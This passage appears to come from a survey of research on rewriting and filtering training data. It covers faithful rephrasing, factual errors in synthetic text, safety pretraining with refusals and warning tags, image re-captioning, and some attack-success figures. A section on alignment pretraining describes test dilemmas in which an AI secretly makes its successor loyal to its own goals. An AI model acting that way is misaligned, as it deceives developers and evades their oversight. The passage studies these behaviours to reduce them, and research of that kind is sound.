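Quality is a small model's rating of the writing. Data influence estimates how much the model in pretraining still has to learn from the text. Faithfulness is either 1 or 0. For reformatted text, the score comes from a 1.7-billion-parameter model that Yu and Xiong fine-tuned on 10,000 labels from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Rephrased text gets a 1 only if its BERTScore is at least 0.65, it is at most 1.25 times as long as the source, and a language model classifies it as keeping the source's structure.

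Yu and Xiong tested three versions of the rewriter on 1,000 pages that were not in its training data. The judge classed 34.8% of the original model's reformatted texts as faithful, meaning that the questions were on topic and the page supported the answers. The share rose to 55.0% after training for quality without the faithfulness reward, and to 96.1% after training with the full reward.

The last figure is probably too high, because the judge that measured faithfulness also supplied the reward. Training this way teaches the rewriter to produce text that the judge scores highly, even where the judge is wrong, and the judge's output differed from about 5% of the labels held back to test it. An independent check of how well the names of people, places and organisations in each reformatted text matched those in its source showed a much smaller improvement. This score, called name recall, was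 above 80% for 76% of the trained rewriter's texts, compared with 62% of the original model's. The check can still miss errors, since a text can have all the right names and make false statements about them.

For rephrasing, training without the faithfulness reward lowered the average BERTScore from 0.68 to 0.52, while training with the full reward raised it to 0.75. Even with the full reward, rewriting can still change the meaning. One source page advises nervous students to imagine themselves "missing problems and staying calm" in an exam, and the trained rewriter changed the advice to "bypassing difficult problems and staying calm".

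The method takes fairly little compute. In an experiment with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, training the rewriter took 29 of the 614 total processor-hours. The largest model the method has been tested on so far has 2 billion parameters.

### Errors in newly written documents

Some methods generate new documents instead of restating old ones, which gives the model more opportunity to make things up. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes one called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. Yang trains a model on real documents and finds pairs of documents on similar subjects, then trains the model to produce the second document of a pair when given the first. The model then writes billions of tokens of text, and Yang trains a new model on the real and synthetic documents together.

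In one example, the real document is a forum post about San Diego coffee houses in which the poster complains that the staff at Café Lestat don't know how to make a good espresso. One of the synthetic documents describes the same café as a standout with amazing baristas, and adds that the city has just under 100 coffee shops, almost half of them on one avenue.

Automated fact-checking of 10,000 documents from each source found verifiable errors in 1.8% of the real ones. The table gives the error rates for the synthetic documents. It also gives the trained models' gains in average accuracy on six question-answering tests, in percentage points, over a model trained on the same real documents repeated 20 times.

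| Model and training tokens | Synthetic documents with errors | Gain from synthetic documents | Gain from many more real documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 15.1% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 8.7% | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6.5% | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Better-trained and larger models made fewer errors, but even the best model's error rate was more than three times that of the real documents. Each rate is the share of documents with at least one error, so a document with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. The 1.8% rate for real documents seems low for web text, so the checker probably misses many errors, and it may miss them at different rates in real and model-written text.

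### Grounding and checking

Grounding means having the model base its answer on a source passage it is given. Yang's thesis also includes an example, in which GPT-4 received articles and short books and wrote about how the people, places and ideas in them were related. The researchers labelled 150 of the resulting sentences. About half were subjective, and the source supported 94% of the rest. The sample was small, and the researchers were judging their own method.

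Answers written without a source can be much less accurate. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) describes a study-abroad advice chatbot trained on answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, an old and comparatively weak model. A model judge found clear factual errors in 11 of 40 sampled answers, often an invented minimum score or a made-up statistic credited to a real organisation. This rate isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's, because a whole answer has more chances to contain an error than a single sentence.

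*It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens and the largest use of grounding here. The dataset comes from 58,698 articles, nearly all from Wikipedia. For its factual questions, one model writes a question about a passage. A second model then writes an answer with its reasoning, using the passage and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the collection. A fifth of the questions are absurd, ambiguous or otherwise unanswerable, so that the trained model learns to refuse, hedge or correct the user.

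The researchers asked the trained models about 500 subjects from the source articles and used another language model to check each claim against Wikipedia. They calculated precision as the share of supported claims among those that Wikipedia either supported or contradicted. A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH scored 79%, compared with 66% for Qwen3-0.6B, which was trained on more than 200 times as many tokens. A larger SYNTH model scored 82%, about the same as two web-trained models of a similar design. The smaller SYNTH model's score excludes the 47% of its claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted.

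It isn't clear how much of this comes from grounding. The pipeline turned each source passage into about 100 times as much text, so the models had unusually heavy practice on the subjects in the test. On 600 subjects from outside the source articles, the larger model declined to answer 67% of the time, and its precision on the answers it gave fell from 82% to 62%. A web-trained model that takes similar compute to run declined only 7% of the time and kept a precision of 81%. The main comparisons in *It's All Training* don't include a model trained on ungrounded answers to the same questions, which would show the effect of grounding more directly.

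A rewriter is also more likely to invent things when the source contains little information. In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a model discard French medical web pages with too little medical content and rewrite the rest. They told the model not to invent medical facts, but to replace names and addresses with fictional ones to protect privacy. Models trained on the rewritten pages did much better on medical language tasks than models trained on the originals, while models trained on pages rewritten with an existing method did worse than those trained on the originals. However, the new method also made the text denser in medical terms and varied its style, so the precautions against invention may not explain the gain.

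Another remedy is to check the claims in the finished text. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) applies this to fine-tuning data. Its pipeline takes documents written by people or a model, removes the claims that a filter marks as incorrect, and merges the rest into a new document. This can remove invented claims but can't restore facts that the writer left out. It would also take a lot of compute for web data if each page needed as many queries as the long hospital notes did. A distilled checker, like the judge that Yu and Xiong trained for SynPro, would use less compute.

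The developer can also keep the original pages in the training data, so that a fact missing from a rewrite is still available. When Liu and colleagues added Mistral's chunked rewrites to the original hospital notes, F1 on diagnosis codes that appeared only ten times rose from 0.04 to 0.10. The rewrites helped despite their errors, although the scores remained very low. Keeping the originals does not remove facts that the rewriting model invented.

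### Whether the errors reach the trained model

False statements in training data can affect a model, as Alber and colleagues showed with a tiny amount of medical misinformation. But rewriting makes text easier to learn from, and on general tests this benefit has so far outweighed the harm from errors. The synthetic documents with a 15.1% error rate made up more than a third of the training tokens in Yang's smallest experiment, and the model still answered more questions correctly, with a gain of 3.4 points on the trivia test TriviaQA.

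Nguyen and colleagues found something similar with ReWire, whose rewrites often add information. They compared 7B models trained on original pages with and without rewrites. Adding rewrites raised accuracy from 23.4% to 26.6% on the version of TruthfulQA in which the model must pick the one true answer, and from 51.3% to 54.3% on a group of world knowledge tests. The 3B models improved too. Both 7B models still got most of the TruthfulQA questions wrong, so this is weak evidence that rewriting makes a model truthful.

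The SynPro experiments compared rewriters with and without the faithfulness reward. Removing the reward lowered a 400-million-parameter model's average score over nine tests from 50.3% to 48.5%. The largest drop was 6.8 points, on a test of common sense. Scores on two of the three science tests rose very slightly, while the third fell by 3.4 points. Faithful rewriting seems to produce better training text, but the reason may have little to do with false facts, since learning false facts should have lowered the model's science scores most.

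None of these comparisons tests the trained model on the facts that rewriting got wrong. Standard tests mostly cover well-known facts, which probably appear correctly many times in the training data. An invented admission score for an obscure university course might appear only once, with nothing to contradict it, and no standard test would reveal whether the model had learned it. A better experiment would train one model on faithful rewrites and another on unfaithful rewrites of the same pages, then question both about the altered facts. The closest experiment so far used the falsified biology papers of O'Brien and colleagues, but the errors varied from paper to paper, and a rewriter that makes the same mistake every time might mislead a model more.

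### Correcting the source's mistakes

A good rewriter could in principle make the data more accurate by correcting false claims. No published study seems to measure how often rewriters do this with ordinary web text, or whether the corrections make the trained model more accurate. Rewriters have fixed errors in code and mathematics, where corrections are easier to check.

Current methods also discourage corrections. SynPro's rephrasing prompt forbids adding claims that aren't in the original text, so a model that follows it can't correct advice about kettles that says water boils at 90 °C. A judge that compares the rewrite only with the source would count a correction as unfaithful.

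Models often leave mistakes alone even without such a rule. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then as part of a routine writing task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when they were presented alone but only 10% within a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 99% to 68%, and the best performer, Qwen3.5-Plus, went from 99% to 80%. The tasks included instructions that discouraged unrequested comments. Each claim also appeared in up to ten versions of a task, and the researchers seem to have counted a single failure to correct it as a failure overall, so the correction rate for one request would be higher than these figures. Still, a model that corrects a wrong boiling point for water when given the claim alone may well repeat the error when rewriting a page that contains it.

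*CECOR* (2026) trains a model in two stages to correct false claims. It first fine-tunes the model on pairs of correct claims and artificially produced false ones. It then rewards the model for correcting real claims that fact-checking datasets list as refuted. In both stages, the training data already identifies which claims are false. A model rewriting web pages would have to find the false claims itself, and if its knowledge were wrong, it could replace a true statement with a false one.

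## Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

A model that was never trained on a recipe for poison gas can't repeat one, but it may also fail to recognise a request for one. If a model needs training on harmful text to handle it well, deleting that text could make the model less safe, and developers would do better to label it as harmful or rewrite it.

### Early experiments with toxic text

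The first experiments were about toxicity, which covers insults, slurs and threats. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) further pretrained existing models on non-toxic text. The models then produced less toxic text without a prompt, but prompts could still elicit it. The researchers suspected that the models had memorised toxic text, or that such text is unusually hard to unlearn.

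Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models worse at recognising such text and at answering questions on most subjects, according to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

Conditional pretraining, which Korbak and colleagues tested in 2023, keeps the bad text and labels it. Software scores the training text against human preferences, then puts one marker before passages that score well and another before those that score badly. Users then begin their prompts with the "good" marker. Maini and colleagues report that, in models with about 100 million parameters, this gave less toxic output than fine-tuning.

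### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li and colleagues went further and added toxic text to clean data. They start from the idea that a language model represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They measure the overlap for a concept *i* as:

entanglement of *i* = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept *j*

Each v is a unit vector in the direction of a concept. Entanglement is 0 if that direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy network with 12 features and only four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the data grew. By analogy, a model trained on little toxic text may represent toxicity along nearly the same line as some harmless concept, so that suppressing one damages the other.

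To test this on real text, they trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in amounts up to a quarter of the data. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic, including steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxicity direction as it generates text.

The table shows how toxic the models' continuations were on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority and other demographic groups. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

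| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan model was worse than the other model before treatment but better after every treatment. The results with strong steering exaggerate this advantage, because strong steering damaged general text prediction more in the 4chan model. Weak steering damaged it about equally in both models, so that result is more convincing. Steering helped most when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data, and helped less above that.

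Even C4 contains some toxic text, so the experiment compares a little exposure to it with a lot. The experiment also tests tone, so the result may not apply to dangerous knowledge such as a recipe for poison gas.

### How Safety Pretraining edits the data

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of exposure without training on the harmful text as written. They began by scoring web pages for harm from 0 to 5. Mild swearing scores 1, stereotypes or a brief mention of self-harm score 3, and slurs or detailed references to crime score 4. Threats, instructions for harm and private personal details score 5, so the household-tips forum page with the gas recipe and the neighbour's phone number would too.

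Two classifiers score each page, and the higher score is used, which favours recall over precision. One is Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight language model prompted with the full rubric. The other is a distilled classifier trained on labels from GPT-4o-mini, with extra toxic examples from 4chan and other collections. Some models the researchers tried did the task very poorly. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave a 4 to an article about home-made robotic sunglasses, apparently because it opened with a joke about the earth ending in a ball of fire.

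Llama 3.1 8B rewrites pages that score from 1 to 3, using a prompt picked at random from a dozen. The prompts ask for formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a talk or a conversation between friends, usually for middle-school pupils. The model has to keep the ideas in the page, explain why any sensitive ideas are sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. Early prompts that asked for a high-level summary produced text so sanitised that it lost important details. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked much better. The rewriting produced 100 billion tokens of recontextualised text.

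Pages that score 4 or 5 become dialogues in which one speaker politely refuses the other's harmful request and, where possible, suggests an alternative. Developers usually teach refusals in fine-tuning, sometimes by having a model revise its answers to follow written principles. Here, the refusals are part of the pretraining data. Software replaces the speakers' labels with various names and occupations so that what the model learns doesn't depend on a chat format.

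A further step turns the refusals into "moral education", ordinary web prose about the ethical point behind each one. The gas recipe might become a short article on settling disputes with neighbours and why poisoning them is wrong.

The last component is the warning tag in unsafe passages. When generating text, SafeBeam drops the candidate continuations most likely to lead to this tag. The researchers tried tags amounting to 3%, 5% and 10% of a passage's length, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

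### What each ingredient added

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data. They then fine-tuned all the models on data that included refusals, after which almost none complied with harmful requests. Differences appeared only after further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. This training is unrelated to safety but tends to make models refuse less often.

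In the table, each row from the third onwards adds an ingredient to the row above. The last column averages nine standard tests.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after maths fine-tuning | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| + rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| + refusals | 25.1% | not reported |
| + moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
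| + warning tags | about 8% | not reported |

The improvement is large, with little loss of general ability. The models also didn't refuse a set of harmless requests that sound harmful any more often. Even before fine-tuning, the full recipe cut the rate at which models completed harmful text from 44% to 11%.

It is harder to say which ingredients matter. The researchers credit moral education with the largest gain, but by their own figures it lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than refusals (8.5) or rewritten pages (10.2). These figures also depend on the order in which the ingredients were added, since the last one has less left to improve.

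The strict rubric may partly explain the poor result for the safest pages. A page can get a 2 for a brief mention of politics or religion, or for mild medical advice without a disclaimer. The result also doesn't apply to specialist knowledge, where removing medical tokens made refusal training easier.

One useful experiment is missing: training a model on the safest pages, the refusals and the moral education, but not the rewritten pages. If that worked just as well, the benefit would come from showing the model good behaviour, and exposure to difficult subjects would matter less.

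The effect of the warning tags is the least clear. Tagging keeps the original harmful passages in the data, and the tagged models also saw some tagged examples in fine-tuning, which the others did not. It is also unclear whether the 8% was measured with SafeBeam or with ordinary generation. Still, using tags only in fine-tuning gave a rate of about 30%, so tagging the pretraining data seems to help.

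All these figures are for harmless fine-tuning. The edited data did not consistently protect models against the deliberate retraining that O'Brien and colleagues tried. The method is useful because it makes a model's good behaviour less fragile in normal use, but it shouldn't reassure anyone who plans to publish the weights.

### Rewriting only what comes next

Training on fully rewritten pages doesn't teach a model to turn an unsafe beginning in a better direction, because the pages no longer contain one. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by leaving the start of a passage unchanged and rewriting only the next 128 tokens. If the forum post begins by describing the noisy neighbour and the two cleaning products, the new continuation might warn against mixing the products.

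The researchers, at Meta, wanted Llama 3.1 8B to write these continuations, but it refused to rewrite unsafe text. They trained it for the job with a simple reward. For a safe continuation, the rewriter scored 1 if it copied the text exactly and 0 otherwise. For an unsafe one, the score was:

reward = (quality + safety) / 2

By the end, the rewriter's output overlapped with the original by about 98% for safe text and about 63% for unsafe text.

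In the full method, the model in training also writes its own continuations, and a second language model acts as a judge, comparing them with the original, the rewrite or both. Training then favours the best candidate. Early on, the judge mostly picks the original or the rewrite because the model's own attempts are poor. Later it increasingly picks the model's attempts.

In one set of experiments, researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. Its safety score, averaged over five test sets, was 85.2 out of 100 after training on the original text and 96.7 after training on rewrites alone. Quality hardly changed, with a judge preferring the model's continuations to those of a fully trained Llama 2 model of the same size 1.3% of the time with original text and 1.6% with rewrites. When the judge could choose between the rewrite and one attempt by the model, the preference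 rate rose to 32.4% and the safety score to 97.5.

Safety scores like these can mislead because nonsense counts as safe. One model, trained on its own attempts with no judge, ended up writing meaningless strings of words and symbols and scored 99.5. The models trained from scratch also wrote badly, which may partly explain why even the one trained on original text scored higher than the fully trained Llama.

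The researchers also continued training that Llama model on data chosen to include a lot of unsafe text. The quality columns show how often the judge preferred each model's continuation to the starting model's, so 50 means no change.

| Further training | Safety | Quality after ordinary text | Quality after unsafe text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Original text | 75.5 | 54.5 | 52.6 |
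| Rewrites only | 86.5 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| Judge picks from 16 attempts | 88.9 | 71.1 | 72.0 |
| Judge picks from original and 16 attempts | 91.1 | 73.6 | 77.7 |
| Judge picks from original, rewrite and 16 attempts | 88.9 | 72.5 | 75.4 |

The best run, which raised safety from 76.9 to 91.1, used no rewritten text. Rewrites alone achieved about two-thirds of that gain, and adding them to the judge's choices made the result slightly worse. Once a model can write its own decent continuations, a good judge seems to matter more than a good rewriter. For a model trained from scratch, rewrites remain the simpler way to get most of the safety benefit.

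The result was weaker than the average on a set of plainly unsafe requests, where the share of safe responses rose only from 39.5% to 49.0%. This model hadn't been fine-tuned to refuse, so it wasn't a finished product, but its pretraining clearly hadn't made refusals unnecessary.

The method is also slow. For every 128 tokens of training text, the judge has to compare 136 pairs drawn from 17 candidates, which are the original and 16 attempts. When the researchers compared each candidate with a single reference instead, the results got worse.

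### Using the judge for factual accuracy

In a separate run without a rewriter, Tan and colleagues had the judge look for factual errors. The judge gave a continuation 1 point if it found no false claims, half a point for possible ones and 0 for definite ones, and the researchers added a score for quality. The model's average score over several factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6, whereas ordinary training on the same dataset raised it only to 44.0.

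Some of that gain is probably an artefact, because the language model that judged the continuations in training, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded most of the tests. The trained model may have picked up habits that this judge scores highly. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, avoids the problem because its multiple-choice questions need no judge. Accuracy rose from 22.4% to 27.7% on the version with one correct answer. That improvement is real but much smaller than the largest gain, from 50.0 to 84.7 on a test of summaries.

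Under its instructions, the judge also treats the original text as true. A continuation that repeated the forum's claim that water boils at 90 °C would count as accurate, so the method can discourage a model from inventing things but does little about errors already in the data. The researchers also found that optimising for either safety or factuality did not improve the other, so a developer who wants both has to reward both.

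### When to start

Maini and colleagues trained on edited data from the first token. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same edited datasets but introduced them at different points. Its models, also with 1.7 billion parameters, trained only on safe pages for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of 600 billion tokens, then on a mixture that included the rewritten pages, refusals and tagged text.

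The best starting point depends on how the finished model generates text. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% of training gave the safest models before fine-tuning, and training on safe pages throughout gave the least safe. After the maths fine-tuning, starting at about 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting immediately worked best, presumably because the method relies on a strong link between the warning tag and unsafe text, and an early start gives the model longer to learn that link.

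For ordinary sampling, the researchers suggest that a model benefits from learning general language and facts before it sees the safety material. Their experiment can't fully show this, because a model that starts later also sees less edited text. They argue that timing must matter too, since safety did not rise steadily with the amount of edited text. That result rules out more edited text always being better, but there may still be a best amount. A fairer test would give every model the same amount of edited text at different times.

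The model trained on rewritten pages from the start scored 12.7% on TriviaQA, a trivia test, while models that got them only after 60% of training, or never, scored about 6%. Safe-only data evidently leaves out many facts that the rewritten pages restore.

### Teaching the model to check itself

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, put safety labels directly after the text they describe, whereas a warning tag can appear anywhere in an unsafe passage, including before the unsafe part. They split each training document into segments of about 100 words and use a small safety classifier to label each one. After each segment, they insert a short "reflection" that gives the label, safe or unsafe, and the type of harm if it is unsafe. They follow an unsafe label with the end-of-text marker. A model trained on this data learns to pause regularly, assess what it has just written,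 and stop if it labels the text unsafe. It needs no special generation method.

They argue that editing the data can't be enough, because a model can work out harmful things from harmless ones. To show this, they made up a set of facts about drugs and their effects. They count stating that a drug causes heart failure as safe, since patients need to know about side effects, but count it as harmful to answer someone who asks which drug would cause heart failure in another person. They then trained small models, with 135 million parameters, on several versions of the data.

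A model trained without any of the harmful answers still gave them 30.6% of the time when the researchers manipulated its input, and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. It had learned the facts in one direction and could use them in the other. Rewriting the harmful answers as warnings led to higher rates, 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. Adding reflections gave rates of 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75% accuracy on safe questions.

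The artificial world favours the argument because its harmful answers are just its safe facts reversed. Much dangerous knowledge isn't a reversal of safe facts, and filters have removed some of it quite effectively. But the poor result for rewriting makes sense, because a warning that a drug causes heart failure still names the drug, just as the recontextualised forum page still names the two products.

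For a more realistic test, Li, Tang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu with reflections added, and compared it with the published Safety Pretraining model. After fine-tuning on deliberately harmful examples, the Safety Pretraining model complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, or more than 60% when using SafeBeam. The model trained with reflections complied with 7%. The two models had different pretraining and fine-tuning data, so the gap isn't all due to the reflections.

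The protection from reflections also depends on the developer keeping control of the model. The tests assumed that the developer could mix a few of its own examples into a customer's fine-tuning data and prompt the model to begin each answer with a reflection. Without these measures, the rate was 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Reflections could be useful for a company that runs its model on its own servers, but they offer little protection once people can download the model.

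One model was trained on reflections in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and another only in fine-tuning. Both kept the habit of reflecting after harmless fine-tuning, but the first kept it for longer under harmful fine-tuning. The first also recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the second, with slightly more false alarms. It was better at recognising unsafe text at every size tested, up to 4 billion parameters, but the gap narrowed as size increased, so adding reflections in pretraining might help less in much larger models.

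### Text about misbehaving AI

Web text also contains a lot about AI, including novels in which machines turn against people and research papers on how models might deceive their developers. A model might learn from such text how an AI behaves, and behave that way when told that it is one. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, using one of O'Brien and colleagues' models as the unfiltered baseline.

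The researchers removed text about AI with a blocklist, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. Separately, they had language models write millions of news articles, lecture transcripts, research papers and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one set of documents and badly in the other. Each set made up about 1% of the training tokens when added to unfiltered data.

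The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two options. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions, some from articles and some from textbook chapters. The added documents covered the same situations as the article questions but not the textbook ones. The table shows how often each model picked the bad option. The last column shows results on the article questions after fine-tuning, with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

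| Pretraining data | Articles | Textbooks | Articles, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Text about AI removed, well-behaved AI added | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Removing the harmful text helped, which is evidence against the idea that a model must see bad examples to behave well. Adding good examples helped far more, whether or not the bad ones were removed. But the good documents often describe the AI considering the harmful option before rejecting it, so these models still saw bad behaviour, along with how to respond to it. Recontextualisation has a similar aim.

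The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI started out worst but, after fine-tuning, was better than the unfiltered model. This resembles the 4chan experiment, in which more exposure made bad behaviour easier to remove. But Tice and colleagues saw this improvement only when the exposure lasted throughout pretraining. When they instead added a smaller amount of the same material in a short extra stage at the end, the model picked the bad option 74% of the time before fine-tuning and 43% of the time afterwards.

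There are several reasons to be cautious about the drop from 45% to 9%. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the unfiltered model may have had little consistent preference. The added documents closely match the test. The improvement carried over to the textbook questions, but those cover similar dilemmas in the same format. Stories about kind and reliable AI companions, which don't resemble the test, helped much less. The researchers trained only one model on each dataset. OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary open model with none of these documents deliberately added, picked the bad option 8% of the time with the same prompt. More thorough training of the usual kind may therefore produce the same result, at least on multiple-choice questions.

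The good documents also lowered the average score on seven general tests from 49% to between 45% and 47%. But they take little compute to try, because a developer could add them to an existing model in an extra stage of training without repeating its pretraining. An extra stage of 1 billion tokens at the end of training, half of them about well-behaved AI, gave a rate of 15% after fine-tuning with no special prompt. Adding ten times as many such documents throughout training gave 13%, and adding none gave 35%.

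## Filtering and re-captioning image datasets

Image generators learn from pictures paired with text, as do vision-language models, which take in a picture and write about it. Developers can replace a bad caption with a better one, but that doesn't change what the picture shows, so they usually remove unsafe pictures, such as violent ones, from the dataset.

### Why web captions are poor training material

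Most captions in web datasets are alt-text, and people who write alt-text leave out what seems obvious. Betker, Goh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, list the usual omissions: the sink in a kitchen, the number and position of objects, their colours and sizes, and any writing in the picture. Some captions don't describe the picture at all. Betker, Goh and colleagues include a photograph of a bathtub captioned "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, include a picture of a woman in red holding a sword, captioned with a headline about Disney delaying three films because of the coronavirus.

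An image generator trained on such pairs has few chances to learn which words go with which visual features. Betker and colleagues think this is why earlier generators often ignored parts of a prompt.

### How re-captioning works

A vision-language model writes the new captions. One part of it, the image encoder, turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model uses these to write a description. The developer sets the length and level of detail through instructions or fine-tuning. Suppose that a holiday photograph shows a fishing boat in the English port of Whitby:

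| Caption | Text |
|---|---|
| Original web text | Whitby weekend!! (14 of 32) |
| Short new caption | A red fishing boat in a harbour. |
| Detailed new caption | A red wooden fishing boat floats beside a stone quay. Two gulls stand on the cabin roof. White letters on the bow spell "Mary Ann", and a row of cottages climbs the hill behind. |
| Detailed caption merged with the web text | A red wooden fishing boat floats beside a stone quay in Whitby. Two gulls stand on the cabin roof. White letters on the bow spell "Mary Ann", and a row of cottages climbs the hill behind. |

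The new captions describe the boat much better, but only the merged one keeps the name of the town. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) merged captions in *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* by having GPT-4o describe each picture and then compare its description with the web text. GPT-4o could add the name of a person or place only if the picture supported it. Without that condition, a photograph of a motorway café from the same trip might get a caption placing it in Whitby.

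A pipeline can also decide what to do with each caption separately. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) does this with a score based on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and texts into vectors (lists of numbers). CLIP's training pushes the vectors of matching pairs to point in similar directions, so the usual measure of a match is the cosine of the angle between them:

match = (image vector · text vector) / (length of image vector × length of text vector)

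If the score is between 0.30 and 0.65, the captioning model uses both the picture and the web text to improve the text. Better matches keep their original text, and worse ones get a new caption.

Developers often keep several captions for each picture and choose one at random each time the picture comes up in training. According to the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), a picture with both original and generated captions gets a generated one 80% of the time. That caption is equally likely to be the short, medium or long version, so each version appears about 27% of the time and the original 20%.

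### How detailed the captions should be

OpenAI made re-captioning popular with its image generator DALL·E 3 in 2023. Betker and colleagues fine-tuned one captioner to describe only the main subject of a picture and another to describe everything, including the background, style and any writing. They then trained three image generators on the same pictures. The first used only the original captions. The other two used 95% new captions, which were short for one generator and detailed for the other. Both of these matched their prompts slightly better than the first when the prompts were ordinary captions, and much better when the prompts were detailed.

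They also tried mixtures with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% detailed captions. The 65% mixture was so far behind that they stopped testing it, and higher shares did better throughout. They kept some human-written text in every mixture so that the generator would not depend on patterns in the captioner's output, such as starting every caption with "a". DALL·E 3 used the 95% mixture. On DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, a vision-language model judged 70.4% of its images correct, compared with 49.0% for DALL·E 2. DALL·E 3 had many other improvements, so the captions don't explain the whole gain.

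Some newer image generators train without short captions. Microsoft's *Lens* (2026) trained on 800 million images with captions written by GPT-4.1, averaging 109 words. In a test on 130 million images, training only on detailed captions worked better than training on brief ones or an equal mix of both.

In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested more mixtures. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects with the right attributes and arrangement. GenEval's prompts are short, so the researchers also had a small language model expand each one into a paragraph.

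| Long captions in the training data | Original short prompts | Same prompt repeated 12 times | Expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The generator trained only on long captions did very badly with short prompts, scoring 0.17. Repeating the prompt 12 times raised the score to 0.49 without adding any information, so much of the problem was the prompt's length. Zeng and colleagues recommend training only on long captions and expanding every prompt. In their results, though, a mixture with 60% long captions did just as well with expanded prompts and more than twice as well with short ones. The mixture seems a better choice for an open-weight generator, whose users may skip the expansion step.

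Long captions also have a drawback that GenEval doesn't measure. Brack and colleagues continued training an early version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, on one million pictures, changing only the captions between runs. Long captions improved how well the images matched the prompts, but made the images less attractive according to an automatic scorer. With short prompts, the images were also bland and alike, often with plain grey backgrounds. This is probably because the generator was trained on captions that described everything in the picture, so it filled in whatever a short prompt left out with the most generic choice. Captions of random length gave the best match to prompts and removed much of the loss in attractiveness and variety.

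Re-captioning also takes a lot of computing power. *Lens* reports 192,000 processor-hours of training, not counting the captioning. *MIRO* (2025) describes an alternative that takes much less computing. Several reward models (models that predict qualities such as attractiveness) score the training images, and the generator receives these scores during training. With the original captions, this method did about as well on GenEval as re-captioning, which scored 0.57. Using both raised the score to 0.68.

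### Finding and classifying pictures

Re-captioning has more mixed effects on models that match pictures with text. In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024), Li, Tu and colleagues used a captioner built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to describe about 1.3 billion web pictures. On average, the new captions were nearly five times as long as the originals. The researchers then trained CLIP models on different mixtures of old and new captions.

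The table shows accuracy in percent. ImageNet tests whether a model can choose a picture's correct label from 1,000 categories. The other two columns measure how well it matches pictures and human-written captions from the COCO dataset.

| New captions | ImageNet labels | Finding the caption for a picture | Finding the picture for a caption |
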